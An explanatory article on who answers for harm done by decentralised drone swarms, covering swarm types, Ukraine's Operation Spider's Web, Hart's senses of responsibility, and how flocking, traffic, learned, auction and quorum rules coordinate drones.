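# Who is responsible for what a drone swarm does when no one controls it centrally?

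## What is a drone swarm without a central controller, and what does it mean to answer for one?

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that adjust their actions to one another during flight. In some swarms, a computer on the ground decides what every aircraft does. In others, each drone works out its own next move from what it senses or from what it receives about nearby drones, and no computer or pilot decides for the group. Engineers call this decentralised control. Much of the inspiration comes from animals such as fish and birds, whose shoals and flocks turn, bunch and scatter together without a leader. Researchers have flown decentralised swarms outdoors and propose using them for search and rescue, farming and environmental monitoring, and armed forces are also interested in them.

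When a swarm of this kind does harm, no pilot has ordered the group's behavior, and perhaps no programmer has specified it. Someone may still have to answer for the harm, but who that is depends on how the drones make decisions and on what "answer for" means.

### Four things people call a swarm

In everyday use, "swarm" has a looser meaning than the definition above. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026), an article on that year's Army Warfighting Experiment, opens with Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russian airbases and describes drone swarms as "large groups of drones working together". At least four arrangements fit that description, and in two of them the drones do not react to one another.

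Drone light shows are the most familiar drone swarms, and they are centrally controlled. Designers fix every flight path before take-off, a ground control station radios each drone its own program, and one or more pilots monitor the flight paths throughout (Ingenia, *How do drone displays work?*). The drones don't need to communicate with each other, so they can be fairly simple. Vásárhelyi, a physicist who spent decades on decentralised swarms and went on to run a drone-show company, observes in *Drone Swarms* (2026) that the largest real swarms, in shows and in military operations, are under central control, and that such systems already reach several thousand aircraft. If a show drone strays, investigators can compare its track with the path a designer planned for it.

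Operation Spider's Web, the Ukrainian attack, worked differently. On 1 June 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) struck Russian military aircraft at four air bases with small drones that it had smuggled close to the runways in trucks. In his address that evening, *A Brilliant Operation Was Carried Out on Enemy Territory* (2025), President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said 117 drones were used, "with a corresponding number of drone operators involved". According to Interfax-Ukraine's *SBU chief on 'Operation Spiderweb'* (2025), SBU head Vasyl Maliuk later told journalists that the pilots came to a control point at five that morning, gave up their phones, and were each given one specific aircraft as a target and a model of the terrain on the way to it.

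They flew by video link over Russian mobile phone networks. An open-source autopilot called ArduPilot kept each drone stable while it waited for delayed commands, according to *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington think tank. According to the same analysis, image-recognition software probably helped the pilots aim at weak points in the final dive, though nobody has confirmed this publicly. The SBU counts 41 aircraft damaged, whereas NATO put the number completely destroyed at 10 to 13, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's SBU releases fresh video of Operation Spiderweb, teases 'new surprises'* (2025).

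None of these accounts describes one drone responding to another. The coordination came from the plan, so Burak Oktenli's *Whose Decision Was It?* (Lieber Institute, 2026) treats the operation as a feat of coordination rather than of machine autonomy. It is also easy to tell who decided, because each drone had a pilot, each pilot had a target, and Zelenskyy said in the address that he had authorised the operation a year and a half earlier.

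In other groups, one aircraft coordinates and the rest follow it. According to Oktenli, analysts at the Royal United Services Institute in London have often seen this pattern in Russian long-range strikes. Investigators can then look for the decision in one place. But an enemy who misleads the leader also misleads every follower, and the person who set the leader's parameters may not have understood what the followers would do once committed.

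That leaves groups in which every drone decides locally. Vásárhelyi's research team has flown 50 to 100 real quadcopters this way and simulated up to 5,000. In Vásárhelyi's terms, the operator defines the "what" of the mission (what to look for, where, and at roughly what speed) and leaves the "how" to the swarm. The drones are interchangeable and settle their routes among themselves in real time. These swarms are still rare outside research. Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025), in *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world*, knew of no commercial deployment of a robot swarm when they wrote, and Vásárhelyi says that market demand for large decentralised drone swarms never developed.

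### Decentralised to what degree?

The line between central and local control is not always sharp. Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025), in *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*, flew ten quadcopters near Bordeaux in April 2025. Each drone had its own controller, a separate program that reacted to the two neighbours with the most influence on it, and no program computed a plan for all ten. But the drones came from a light-show company whose flight system took its commands through a control centre on the ground. The drones sent their positions and velocities to the ground station once a second and received new target positions from the ground twice a second. The same system handled take-off and landing and kept the drones inside the permitted airspace.

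Whether that swarm was decentralised depends on what one wants to know about it. The decisions used local information, which is what matters for explaining how the group moved, but the commands all passed through one place. If the ground link had failed, all ten drones would have stopped receiving commands together. Avoiding that kind of shared failure is a large part of the case for decentralised control.

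How a swarm's communication and control are arranged matters a good deal for responsibility. A ground station can keep a single record of what every drone did, and its operator may be able to bring the whole group down. An operator with that power might well have a duty to use it. Vásárhelyi expects hybrids to work best in most practical systems, with local decisions for jobs such as last-minute collision avoidance and central control for as much of the rest as possible. If that is right, few real swarms will be entirely without central control.

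### One drone's rule and the group's behaviour

A local rule is the set of instructions that a drone follows, using information about itself and the drones near it. Engineers can write the rule by hand, or machine learning can produce it. In the Bordeaux experiment, the rule made each drone turn partly towards its two neighbours and partly to match their heading. A number called the alignment gain set how strongly it matched their heading.

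Group-level behaviour is a property of the whole swarm. Verdoucq and colleagues measured how closely the drones' headings agreed, how widely the group spread, and how close the nearest two drones came to each other. None of these can be measured from one drone alone. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a proposed process for showing that a robot swarm is safe, uses the example of robots that store and fetch coats at a public event. One of the requirements is that fewer than 10 percent of the robots may be standing still outside the delivery site at any given time. In a large swarm, no robot can meet or break that requirement by itself.

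Emergent behaviour is group-level behaviour that arises from the drones' interactions and appears in no drone's local rule. Definitions vary slightly. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) applies the term to patterns that arise from local perception and interaction, and excludes anything that designers specified robot by robot or prescribed through a central controller. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) also requires the pattern to be interesting according to some measure that an observer has chosen. The choice of measure matters in practice, because a test team that counts collisions but never measures spread will learn nothing about how the swarm spreads.

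Emergent behaviour can be wanted or unwanted, foreseeable or unforeseeable. In ordinary engineering an emergent property is a bug, as Winfield and colleagues put it, but in a swarm it is what the designers want. A flock that holds a common heading shows emergent behaviour, and so does one that breaks up. Calling a failure emergent therefore explains where it came from, but not whether someone should have foreseen it.

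### An invented case: the helicopter that turned away

The following case is invented. A fire service wants drones that can search burning forest for stranded people. A manufacturer supplies drones with a local rule that makes them fly as a flock and pulls each one loosely towards the search area, but sets no hard boundary. The team tests ten drones over forest fires, and every time they keep a common heading and stay inside the area, because they stay together. The aviation authority approves the system.

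At a later, bigger fire, the operator launches twenty drones with the same software and settings. After a few minutes, the group loses its common heading. The drones spread out, several cross the edge of the search area, and the pilot of a rescue helicopter sees them ahead and turns away. Investigators later check the logs and find that all twenty drones followed their rule throughout.

The failure is not far-fetched: in the simulations of Verdoucq and colleagues, a flock of twenty needed a substantially higher alignment gain than a flock of ten to agree on a heading equally well. The candidates for responsibility are:

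- the rule's author, who chose the alignment gain and left out a boundary;
- the maker, who sold the drones on the strength of tests with ten;
- the operator, who launched twenty;
- the approving authority, which let the system fly;
- the fire service, which wanted the search and had a helicopter working over the same fire.

The list does not include the swarm itself. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) hold that an AI-based system can cause harm and have tasks, but cannot be morally or legally responsible, because it cannot choose to act otherwise and no legal system treats it as a person. The same reasons seem to apply to a swarm, although they suggest that swarms might one day need their own category in the scheme.

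### What "responsible" can mean here

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart told a story about a drunken sea captain to show the different meanings of "responsible". Karin Boxer quotes it in Pulman's essay collection *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because that was his job. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship because he caused it. Courts found him responsible in criminal and civil proceedings, and he was morally responsible for the deaths. He maintained that the winter storms were responsible. A storm can be responsible in the sense of causing a wreck, but it has no duties and can't be held liable in court. Porter and colleagues base their account of AI systems on Hart's distinctions, and most of what follows draws on them.

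**Causing harm** is the least demanding sense. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough to produce the result. In the helicopter case, the alignment gain, the missing boundary, the launch of twenty drones and the helicopter's route all pass that test. Nobody would blame the helicopter pilot for flying to a rescue, so a list of causes does little to settle who is to blame.

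**Having a duty** comes from a person's role, and the duty exists before anything goes wrong. The relevant duty here is to check that twenty drones behave like ten, and quite possibly nobody had it. The maker may have assumed that operators would stay within the tested number, while the operator may have assumed that approval covered any number. *What's my role?* (2024), which applies the same distinctions to safety-critical AI, lists the ways such duties fail: people leave them unassigned, assign them twice, or do not tell the person concerned. Porter and colleagues add that a duty should be clear and achievable for whoever has it. An instruction to "supervise the swarm" would be unclear and hard to achieve if the operator could not steer it.

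**Deserving blame** requires more. On Porter and colleagues' account, the person must have been a cause of the harm, been able to choose otherwise, been in a position to foresee the consequences, and fallen short of a moral duty or of the care that people generally owe one another. In the helicopter case, foresight is the hardest condition to establish. The operator freely chose to launch twenty drones but may have had no reason to think that the number mattered. The rule's author may have known that it mattered without knowing that anyone would launch twenty. The knowledge and the control may therefore have belonged to different people.

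**Owing compensation** is a legal matter, and it does not always coincide with blame. In common-law countries, a negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused and that falls within the scope of the duty. Strict product liability can make a manufacturer liable without proof of carelessness, and under vicarious liability an employer pays for an employee's wrong. Porter and colleagues describe causation as a necessary condition of liability, whereas *What's my role?* says that a party can be vicariously responsible without having contributed to the harm. The two statements are compatible if someone must have caused the harm, but not necessarily the party who pays for it. Conversely, if the helicopter's detour injured no one and damaged nothing, there may be nothing to compensate, however careless people were.

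**Having to give an account** is different again. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a supervisory agency. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing the drones' flight logs would not be enough, because that would not entitle anyone in particular to question the maker about them. The obligation doesn't depend on guilt. The maker might have to explain to an inquiry why it tested only ten drones, and be cleared after giving a good answer. Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" differently, to mean deserving blame.

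The operator is the easiest of the five to single out because they pressed the button. Porter and colleagues warn against putting blame and liability on the nearest human, who is often not the most culpable. Under Vásárhelyi's division of labour, the operator had no say in how the drones moved, but did choose the number of drones, which was part of the "what". Whether a careful operator could have known that this choice would change the "how" depends on what was in the rule.

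## How do drones coordinate their flight by local rules?

Many local rules for drones descend from computer animation. In 1987 Craig Reynolds published a method for animating flocks in which every simulated bird follows three rules: avoid hitting neighbours (separation), match their velocity (alignment), and stay close to the group (cohesion). In 1995 the physicist Tamás Vicsek and colleagues showed with a simpler model that alignment alone can get a whole group moving in the same direction. Each particle in the model took the average direction of its neighbours, plus some random error, and the group aligned if the error was small enough.

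A real drone needs time to brake, may have its own position wrong by two or three metres, and receives data about its neighbours late, whereas an animator can give a simulated bird perfect information and let it turn instantly. Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues (2018) warn in *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments* that flocking models which are stable in idealised simulations quickly start to oscillate under such real conditions. Much of the work on drone rules since then has dealt with delay and error.

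### A rule for drone traffic

*Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones* (Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues, 2023) presents a local rule in enough detail to follow step by step. The rule handles traffic, where every drone has its own destination, rather than flocking. *Coordinated dense aerial traffic with self-driving drones* (Balázs and Vásárhelyi, 2018) describes traffic as a much harder problem than flocking, because drones in a flock move together and conflict only at walls and obstacles.

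Each drone broadcasts its position, velocity and destination several times a second and receives the same data from the drones around it. From these its onboard computer works out the velocity it should have at that moment:

desired velocity = repulsion + friction + self-drive

All three terms are velocities, each with a size and a direction, and the computer adds them as vectors. Self-drive steers the drone to its destination around the others. Repulsion and friction work more like reflexes, correcting situations that self-drive fails to prevent.

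Repulsion comes only from neighbours closer than a set distance, *R*₀:

repulsion = the sum, over all neighbours closer than *R*₀, of *p* × (*R*₀ − *d*) × **u**

Here *d* is the distance to the neighbour, *p* is a number that sets the strength of the push, and **u** is the direction of the push. If, for example, *R*₀ were 10 metres and *p* were 0.5 per second, a neighbour 8 metres away would add a push of 1 metre per second, and one 4 metres away would add 3 metres per second. The push is zero at 10 metres, so it builds up gradually as the drones approach each other.

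Balázs and colleagues angle the push slightly instead of pointing it straight away from the neighbour, because a straight push often drives drones back from their destinations and can make the whole group swing back and forth. With the angled push, drones that meet head-on mostly move sideways past each other. Drones flying roughly the same way separate mainly along their direction of travel, so they tend to form lanes.

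Friction reduces the difference in velocity between a drone and a neighbour. It acts when the difference is too large for the two to remove safely by braking within the distance between them, so close drones must match each other better than distant ones. In a flock, a drone can apply friction to every neighbour, but drones in traffic have different destinations and so need different velocities. A drone in traffic therefore applies friction to any neighbour that is both approaching it and between it and its destination, and ignores any neighbour that meets neither condition. If a neighbour meets only one, the drone applies friction unless the neighbour's velocity would take the drone away from its own destination.

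Self-drive does most of the steering. The computer begins with the obvious candidate, which is to fly straight at the destination at the preferred speed, and checks it against every neighbour. A neighbour counts as a threat only if all of the following are true:

- on their present courses, the two drones would pass within an avoidance radius of about 12 metres;
- they are closing faster than the drone could safely handle at that distance;
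- the drone is itself moving at least partly towards the neighbour;
- the two would get too close before the drone reaches its destination.

The condition about the drone's own movement works like a rule of the road. If a faster drone comes up from behind, self-drive makes the faster drone responsible for avoiding a collision, because the drone in front is not moving towards the one behind.

When no neighbour is a threat, the drone keeps the candidate velocity. Otherwise it deals with the neighbour that would get too close soonest, and looks for a new velocity as follows:

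1. It rules out every velocity that would still take it inside the avoidance radius.
2. It rules out any that would make it pass the neighbour on the other side. If it was going to pass slightly behind, it must still pass behind.
3. It rules out any that are faster than the velocity it has just rejected.
4. It rules out any that approach the neighbour too fast for it to stop in time.
5. From what remains, it picks the velocity that preserves as much as possible of the rejected one.

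The computer then checks the new velocity for threats again, because avoiding one neighbour may create a conflict with another, and repeats the process until no threats remain. If these changes leave the drone slow and pointing away from its destination, the computer runs the same checks on a velocity straight towards the destination at the reduced speed, and uses that velocity if it passes.

The drones rarely fly the best possible route. Balázs and colleagues did not try to compute it, because the onboard computers were too slow and because wind, sensor noise or a lost message can spoil any long plan. In their field trial, the computer sent the autopilot a new velocity 20 times a second, so each velocity only had to work until the next one.

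The rule depends on how the other drones behave, even though nothing in it describes the group. Balázs and colleagues write that the scheme benefits everyone "as long as the common rules are followed by everyone". A drone that ran different software or broadcast the wrong destination would make its neighbours' calculations unreliable, even if those neighbours followed the rule correctly.

The rule can give one drone priority over another, as traffic law does for ambulances. The drone with priority uses a radius of about 5 metres instead of 12, so the other does most of the dodging, although repulsion still applies to both. In the published version, someone must set these priorities before the flight, and the drones can't change them in the air.

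### Traffic flow against collision risk

Balázs and colleagues first tested the rule on 100 simulated drones, which flew at up to 8 metres per second between random points on the edges of a square. They measured arrivals per second and collision risk, which was the share of all pairs of drones within 3 metres of each other, averaged over ten minutes.

The best result came in a square with sides of 275 metres, where nearly two drones arrived every second and Balázs and colleagues call the risk tolerably low. When they switched off all interaction between the drones, the risk at that density was about 2,500 times higher. In larger squares the drones flew more directly and the risk fell almost to zero, but fewer arrived per second because they had further to go.

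The drones' stopping distance helps to explain why flow was best in a square 275 metres wide. A hundred drones in a square that size are typically about 27.5 metres apart. A drone flying at 8 metres per second that reacts after one second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared covers 8 metres before it reacts and about 5.3 metres while braking. Two drones meeting head-on therefore need nearly 27 metres between them to stop in time, just under the typical spacing.

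A maker could do that calculation before selling the drones and state a maximum density in the operating manual. An operator who flew the drones closer together than that would find it hard to argue that the extra risk was unforeseeable. If the manual gave no limit, the maker would be harder to excuse.

A "tolerably low" risk is still above zero. On this measure, a risk of one in a million corresponds to about six dangerously close encounters among 100 drones in ten minutes. Balázs and colleagues say that random noise makes it impossible in principle to guarantee zero risk. They advise choosing a density at which the risk is tolerable, given the price of a drone and the damage a collision could do. Larger avoidance and repulsion distances reduce the risk further but slow the traffic.

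The algorithm does not determine how much risk is acceptable. Somebody has to decide that for each use, and the answer will differ between an empty field and a city street.

### The hundred-drone trial

Balázs and colleagues then flew 100 real quadcopters inside a circle of 125-metre radius. The drones flew in two layers 14 metres apart, travelling at 6 metres per second towards random points on the edge of the circle. Every drone ran the algorithm on its own computer and broadcast its data ten times a second over a low-power wireless network, which typically reached only nearby drones.

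There were no collisions during the flight. The team recovered the logs of 97 drones and analysed a 400-second stretch. In that stretch, drones broke the 3-metre safety distance a few times but never came closer than 1.5 metres.

The trial also allowed a check on the reality gap, the difference between a swarm's behaviour in simulation and in physical flight. The drones made progress towards their destinations at an average of 3.57 metres per second in the air and 3.52 in a simulation with the same settings. Yet Balázs and colleagues advise anyone who repeats the experiment to allow for a larger reality gap and increase the avoidance radius, to get rid of the "occasional dangerous spikes" in how close the drones came. A simulation can evidently predict the average flow of traffic almost perfectly and still be unsafe to rely on for predicting the worst moments, which matter more for a safety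 decision.

A ground station did help the drones by sending corrections that made their satellite positions more accurate. The algorithm works without these corrections, but the drones would then have had to keep further apart and use a larger area. Each drone also had its own emergency procedure, which made it fly home or land if it detected a serious fault.

### Earlier flocks of ten and thirty

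The friction term originated years earlier, when the same research group had to deal with delays in its drones' communication and response. In *Outdoor flocking and formation flight with autonomous aerial robots*, Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues (2014) described their flock of up to ten drones as the first decentralised flock of multicopters to fly stably outdoors. A drone's position data typically took about 0.4 seconds to reach its neighbours, with occasional gaps of several seconds, and a drone took about 1.5 seconds to respond fully to a change in its target velocity.

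With delays like these, repulsion can make drones oscillate. Two drones that get too close push apart, but by the time they respond they have moved on, so they overshoot and have to correct again. The oscillation can spread to nearby drones. Vásárhelyi and colleagues compare it to the phantom traffic jams that drivers' slow reactions cause on motorways. Repulsion strong enough to prevent every crash caused the oscillations, and the team used friction to damp them.

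The 2014 rule did not scale to speeds above 4 metres per second, because it handled the drones' limited braking power badly. So for the 2018 flock, Vásárhelyi and colleagues tied friction to a braking curve, as the traffic rule later did. They flew 30 drones without collisions at 4, 6 and 8 metres per second, all at a single altitude and in some flights around virtual obstacles. The closest distances between drones ranged from about 5 to 15 metres. The rule had no cohesion term. The group stayed together because each drone's software turned it away from virtual walls around the flight area.

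The 2018 rule has 11 numbers that someone has to set, and the effect of each depends on the others. Vásárhelyi and colleagues chose them with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many combinations, keeps the ones that score best and varies them again. Each search ran 15,000 simulated ten-minute flights and took two to six days on a supercomputer. Combinations scored higher when the drones flew fast, matched velocities, stayed connected and avoided collisions.

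Gentle repulsion that began at a long distance worked better than the strong, short-range repulsion the researchers had expected. The search also favoured settings that produced dense flocks and occasional crashes, because a few collisions lowered the score only slightly. Such crashes would be unacceptable with real aircraft, so the team increased the repulsion by hand before the outdoor flights.

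Even this "written" rule had several sources. People wrote the formulas and the scoring system, a search algorithm proposed the values, and people overruled some of them. If weak repulsion later caused an accident, the search algorithm would be a poor excuse, because the team knew what the algorithm had been set to optimise and knew that the optimum was not safe enough to fly.

### Cameras, laser scanners and planning

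These swarms depend on satellite positions and radio, which can both fail near tall buildings or under jamming. Other teams have made each drone look for its neighbours instead. *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) lists several real flights of this kind, including three drones that flocked outdoors using ordinary cameras, four in a forest that used ultraviolet sensing, and six in a controlled indoor space. The groups are small, partly because cameras work poorly in changing light, a single camera gives poor distance estimates, and a set of cameras that covers every direction needs a lot of computing power. Choi and colleagues use a rotating laser scanner, or LiDAR, which measures distance directly.

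Simple rules can also fail around obstacles. If a drone's destination lies behind a wall, the rule that steers it toward the destination and the rule that steers it away from the wall can cancel out, and the drone gets stuck. One remedy is for each drone to plan a path some way ahead and keep revising it, rather than react only to the present moment. Planning takes more onboard computing, and the drones often have to exchange their planned paths.

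Drones that plan their motion have flown in swarms, though often in small numbers outdoors. *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms* (2026) reports flying 15 tiny quadcopters indoors, where a motion-capture system measured their positions 120 times a second. Four larger ones flew outdoors without that system and located themselves by LiDAR.

The two approaches can also work together. In *GO-Flock* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a planner chooses one point near the edge of an obstacle for the drone to aim at, and a written flocking rule handles the rest. The test used six real drones and three simulated ones, flying among simulated trees. All nine copies of the program ran on one workstation, so this swarm, like the Bordeaux flock, had a single point of failure.

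### Rules that a neural network learns

In a learned rule, a neural network turns what the drone senses into a command, such as a velocity. The network is a very large formula, and training sets the numbers in it. The developers choose what sensor data the network receives, which situations it trains in, and what counts as doing well, but they don't choose the numbers one by one.

One way to train a network is to have it copy a written rule. *Learning Vision-based Cohesive Flight in Drone Swarms* (Schilling, Lecoeur and colleagues, 2018) did this in simulation with nine drones. The simulator had every drone's position, so it could calculate the command that a Reynolds-style rule would give. The network was trained to produce the same command from camera images alone.

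Schilling and colleagues first trained the network on flights steered by the written rule, but the drones collided when the network steered them. The rule had kept the training drones out of danger, so the network had seen too few dangerous situations to learn how to escape them. The team then flew the training drones along random straight lines to encourage near-collisions and scattering. After that, the network kept the flock together without collisions. A gap in the training data can thus do as much harm as a missing line of code, and a reviewer who reads only the code won't find it.

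Reinforcement learning trains a network without giving it a rule to copy. The network tries actions in simulation, receives a score, and gradually adjusts to score higher. Choi and colleagues used this method to train drones to stay near their neighbours while avoiding collisions, and flew five of them indoors and outdoors with no radio contact between them. Only one drone had the route. The other four had no destination and could not tell which drone was the leader, but they followed it because they stayed with the group.

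The team deliberately left alignment out of the training. If every follower matched the average velocity of the drones around it, the leader would have less influence when it turned, and the group might lose the leader. As a result, whoever loads the leader's route effectively steers all five drones, even though the other four have no record of that route.

A learned rule can also produce manoeuvres its developers did not specify. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Newton's Laws*, trained a network to keep to a target velocity, avoid obstacles and fly smoothly. The training treated other drones only as moving obstacles. The team then put three real drones on each side of a gate too narrow for all six at once and had the two groups swap places. All six got through without communicating. Some waited, some followed another drone, and some backed away to let others pass, although nothing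 in the training objective rewarded cooperation.

An external motion-capture system supplied the drones with their velocities and the directions to their goals. The work later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Learning vision-based agile flight via differentiable physics* (2025).

The traffic rule of Balázs and colleagues also makes drones wait their turn. A drone queues if another drone is closer to nearly the same destination, and an engineer can identify that condition as the cause. No one can point to a similar condition in Zhang and colleagues' network. An investigator could replay the sensor data and see the drone back away again, but would need further experiments to explain why.

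### How well learned rules fly

Teams have reported several flights with learned rules since late 2025. In *LEARN* (2025), six tiny quadcopters ran a learned policy entirely on their onboard computers, indoors and outdoors, with collision rates near zero. *Decentralized End-to-End Multi-AAV Pursuit Using Predictive Spatio-Temporal Observation via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes drones that learned in simulation to chase and surround another drone, then did so outdoors among obstacles with no further training. The test was easier than a real pursuit because the pursuers did not have to detect the target themselves. A shared tracking system gave them its position while it was observable.

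Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report the broadest results, in *Probabilistic Energy Modeling Unifies Versatile Swarm Control*. They trained separate networks for crossing obstacle courses, racing, holding formations and tracking, then a small additional network to blend them according to the task and the surroundings. Up to 16 real drones flew with the combined rule, which worked without retraining on two kinds of aircraft, indoors and in woodland without satellite positioning. It succeeded in 96 to 100 percent of simulated runs with 10 to 100 drones and 10 to 50 obstacles.

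Zhou and colleagues ran the same simulations with older methods, including the 2018 flocking rule. The written rules did worse as obstacles became denser, and one of them succeeded less than 10 percent of the time. This is good evidence that learned rules work better among dense obstacles, but weaker evidence about written rules in general. The 2018 rule has 11 numbers that must be tuned for each system, so its score depends partly on how well Zhou and colleagues tuned them. In physical flight, the written rule of Balázs and colleagues has also handled far more drones, 100 against 16, although in open air.

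To find out which neighbours influenced a drone most, Zhou and colleagues had to train a second, simpler model to predict how much weight their network gave to each neighbour. The simpler model accounted for about 62 percent of the variation in those weights. Distance mattered most, but the network also gave more weight to neighbours that were about to hit an obstacle, even when the drone itself was safe. Zhou and colleagues caution that these are associations and do not show that weighting neighbours this way improves the flight.

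They also acknowledge that they have no formal safety guarantee if sensing, communication or positioning deteriorates badly. In one indoor race, the gap between drones shrank almost to the 5-centimetre collision threshold. Balázs and colleagues, who used written rules, could not promise zero risk either. But engineers can see which distance to increase in a written rule, whereas with a learned one they may have to change the training and retest the whole behaviour.

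The reality gap affects both kinds of rule, and it can be severe with learned ones. The review *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026) calls it a primary cause of failure in learned controllers and gives motor delay as an example. Simulators often assume that a motor responds at once, but the motors of very small drones take about 0.15 seconds. A network trained without that delay can make a real drone oscillate violently. Engineers can measure the delay before the drone flies, so a developer who left it out of the training could not easily blame the network for the oscillation.

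## How do military swarms share out tasks and decisions?

A flocking or traffic rule keeps drones from hitting each other, but it does not settle which drone inspects which building or when the whole group should move to the next area. A swarm without a central controller needs a way to divide the work, such as an auction, and a way to agree, such as a quorum. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, list both auctions and voting among the ways a military swarm might coordinate. It is much harder to establish which armed forces have flown swarms that use these methods.

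### An auction with three drones

*Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) presented two auction methods that researchers still build on. In the simpler one, each drone takes one task at a time, while in the consensus-based bundle algorithm, each takes an ordered list of tasks. Neither method has an auctioneer. Each drone keeps a table of the highest bid it has received for every task and which drone made it. A bid is a number that a drone's software calculates, for instance from the drone's distance to the task.

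Suppose three drones have to inspect a bridge, a farm and a road, and their software scores the tasks like this:

| | Bridge | Farm | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Drone B | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Drone C | 5 | 3 | 6 |

The simpler auction then runs as follows:

1. Each drone bids for its highest-scoring task. A bids 9 for the bridge, B bids 8 for the bridge, and C bids 6 for the road.
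2. The drones send their bids to their neighbours, which pass them on. All three tables now list A as the winner of the bridge and C as the winner of the road.
3. B has lost the bridge, so its software looks for another task that it can win. Its score of 3 for the road does not beat C's 6, but nobody has bid for the farm. B bids 4 and gets it.

The scores add up to 19, but they would have added up to 22 if A had taken the farm and B the bridge. The auction missed that solution because it compared only the two bids for the bridge, not what each drone would do instead. The bundle algorithm is proven to reach at least half of the best possible total, under certain assumptions about the scoring. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) still cites that guarantee.

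In the bundle algorithm, a drone builds its list by adding whichever task is worth most given the tasks already on it. If another drone outbids it for a task, it must give up that task and every later one, because the software scored the later tasks assuming the drone would do the lost one first. For example, if a drone's list is bridge, farm, road and it loses the bridge, it must bid again for the farm and the road, so one new bid can change the work of several drones.

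A person, not a drone, chooses the scoring formula and decides how much distance, battery charge or danger should count. That choice affects the result of every auction. An investigator could see from the log of bids which drone won a task, but would have to look at the formula to find out why its bid was highest.

### When a message goes missing

Now suppose A's bid of 9 never reaches B, either directly or through C. B's table still lists B's own 8 as the highest bid for the bridge, so A and B both fly there and no drone flies to the farm. If the drones keep repeating their full tables, a later message will probably correct B's table. Some versions save radio time by sending only the entries that have changed, and the error may then last longer.

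A task can also go undone after an auction that worked correctly. Suppose drone A wins the bridge inspection, turns back with a low battery and sends a message releasing the task. If that message is lost, B's and C's tables still list A's bid of 9, which beats their own bids of 8 and 5. Neither will inspect the bridge unless the designers made old bids expire.

Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, measured the effect of lost messages by simulating four robots that had to visit ten places on a grid. They compared six methods of sharing out the visits. A robot struck a place off its list after going there or receiving a report that another robot had. When reports got lost, robots went to places that others had already visited. With the methods set to keep total travel low, the best method averaged about 1.2 repeat visits per mission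 across 24 kinds of poor communication, and the worst averaged 3.4. Each mission continued until the robots had visited all ten places, so these figures cover duplicated work but not work that a real swarm might leave undone.

In a separate test, the robots stood still and tried to agree on a complete plan before moving. With perfect communication, a version of the bundle algorithm designed for irregular messages reached a stable plan in 98 of 100 cases. When the simulation dropped half of the messages, the algorithm reached one in only 9. In another 26 cases, the robots reached a conflict-free plan at some point but did not keep to it.

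Two other methods succeeded in all 100 cases even with half the messages lost. One of them uses no bids; each robot solves the whole allocation problem by itself, and all the robots reach the same answer if they start from the same data. They did in this test, and there were no bids to lose, so a perfect score was to be expected. When the robots moved about and received different reports, the same method averaged 1.7 repeat visits per mission under poor communication. A maker who quoted only the stationary test would give buyers far too good an impression of how the swarm copes with jamming.

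### A quorum of six out of ten

An auction sends drones to different places, whereas a quorum makes the group do something together once enough of its members agree. Suppose ten drones are searching for a mobile radar and should all close in to photograph it once six of them have identified it. One way to do this is:

1. Each drone's software checks its own camera images and sets its vote to yes or no.
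2. The drone broadcasts a yes vote together with its identity number, and passes on the yes votes that it receives.
3. Each drone keeps a list of the identity numbers that have voted yes.
4. When the list on a drone reaches six, that drone closes in.

*Buzz* (2015), which presents a programming language for robot swarms, describes a quorum of this kind. The quorum uses a shared table with one entry per robot, so repeated yes votes from the same drone count only once.

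The ten drones' lists might not all reach six votes at the same time. If only seven drones receive the sixth vote, those seven close in while the other three keep searching.

Some designs leave out the identity numbers, which saves memory and makes it easier to enlarge the swarm. *Stochastic Filtering for Quorum Sensing in Robot Swarms under Anonymous Communication* (Oddi, Reina and Trianni, 2026) examines swarms of this kind. Each robot stores the latest messages it has received and calculates what share are in favour, but it cannot tell whether two messages came from the same sender.

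In a swarm of ten drones, one drone could act without enough support because it counts repeated messages as separate votes. Each drone stores nine messages and closes in if at least 60 percent of them are yes votes. Only four drones have voted yes, but a drone flying near three of them receives two messages from each, plus three no votes from other drones. It therefore counts six yes votes out of nine, or 67 percent, and closes in, although the group is two votes short of 60 percent.

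Oddi and colleagues simulated groups of 25 and 100 small ground robots whose votes were fixed from the start. With the simplest method, the robots usually needed a majority well above the threshold before they reliably detected a quorum. But when more than 90 percent were in favour and the threshold was higher still, they sometimes detected a quorum that did not exist. Shuffling the stored messages, so that some older ones survived, made the robots more accurate but slower. Ignoring some of the stored messages made wrong readings rarer, but each one tended to last longer. Oddi and colleagues warn that if only part of a swarm detects the quorum, the group may split.

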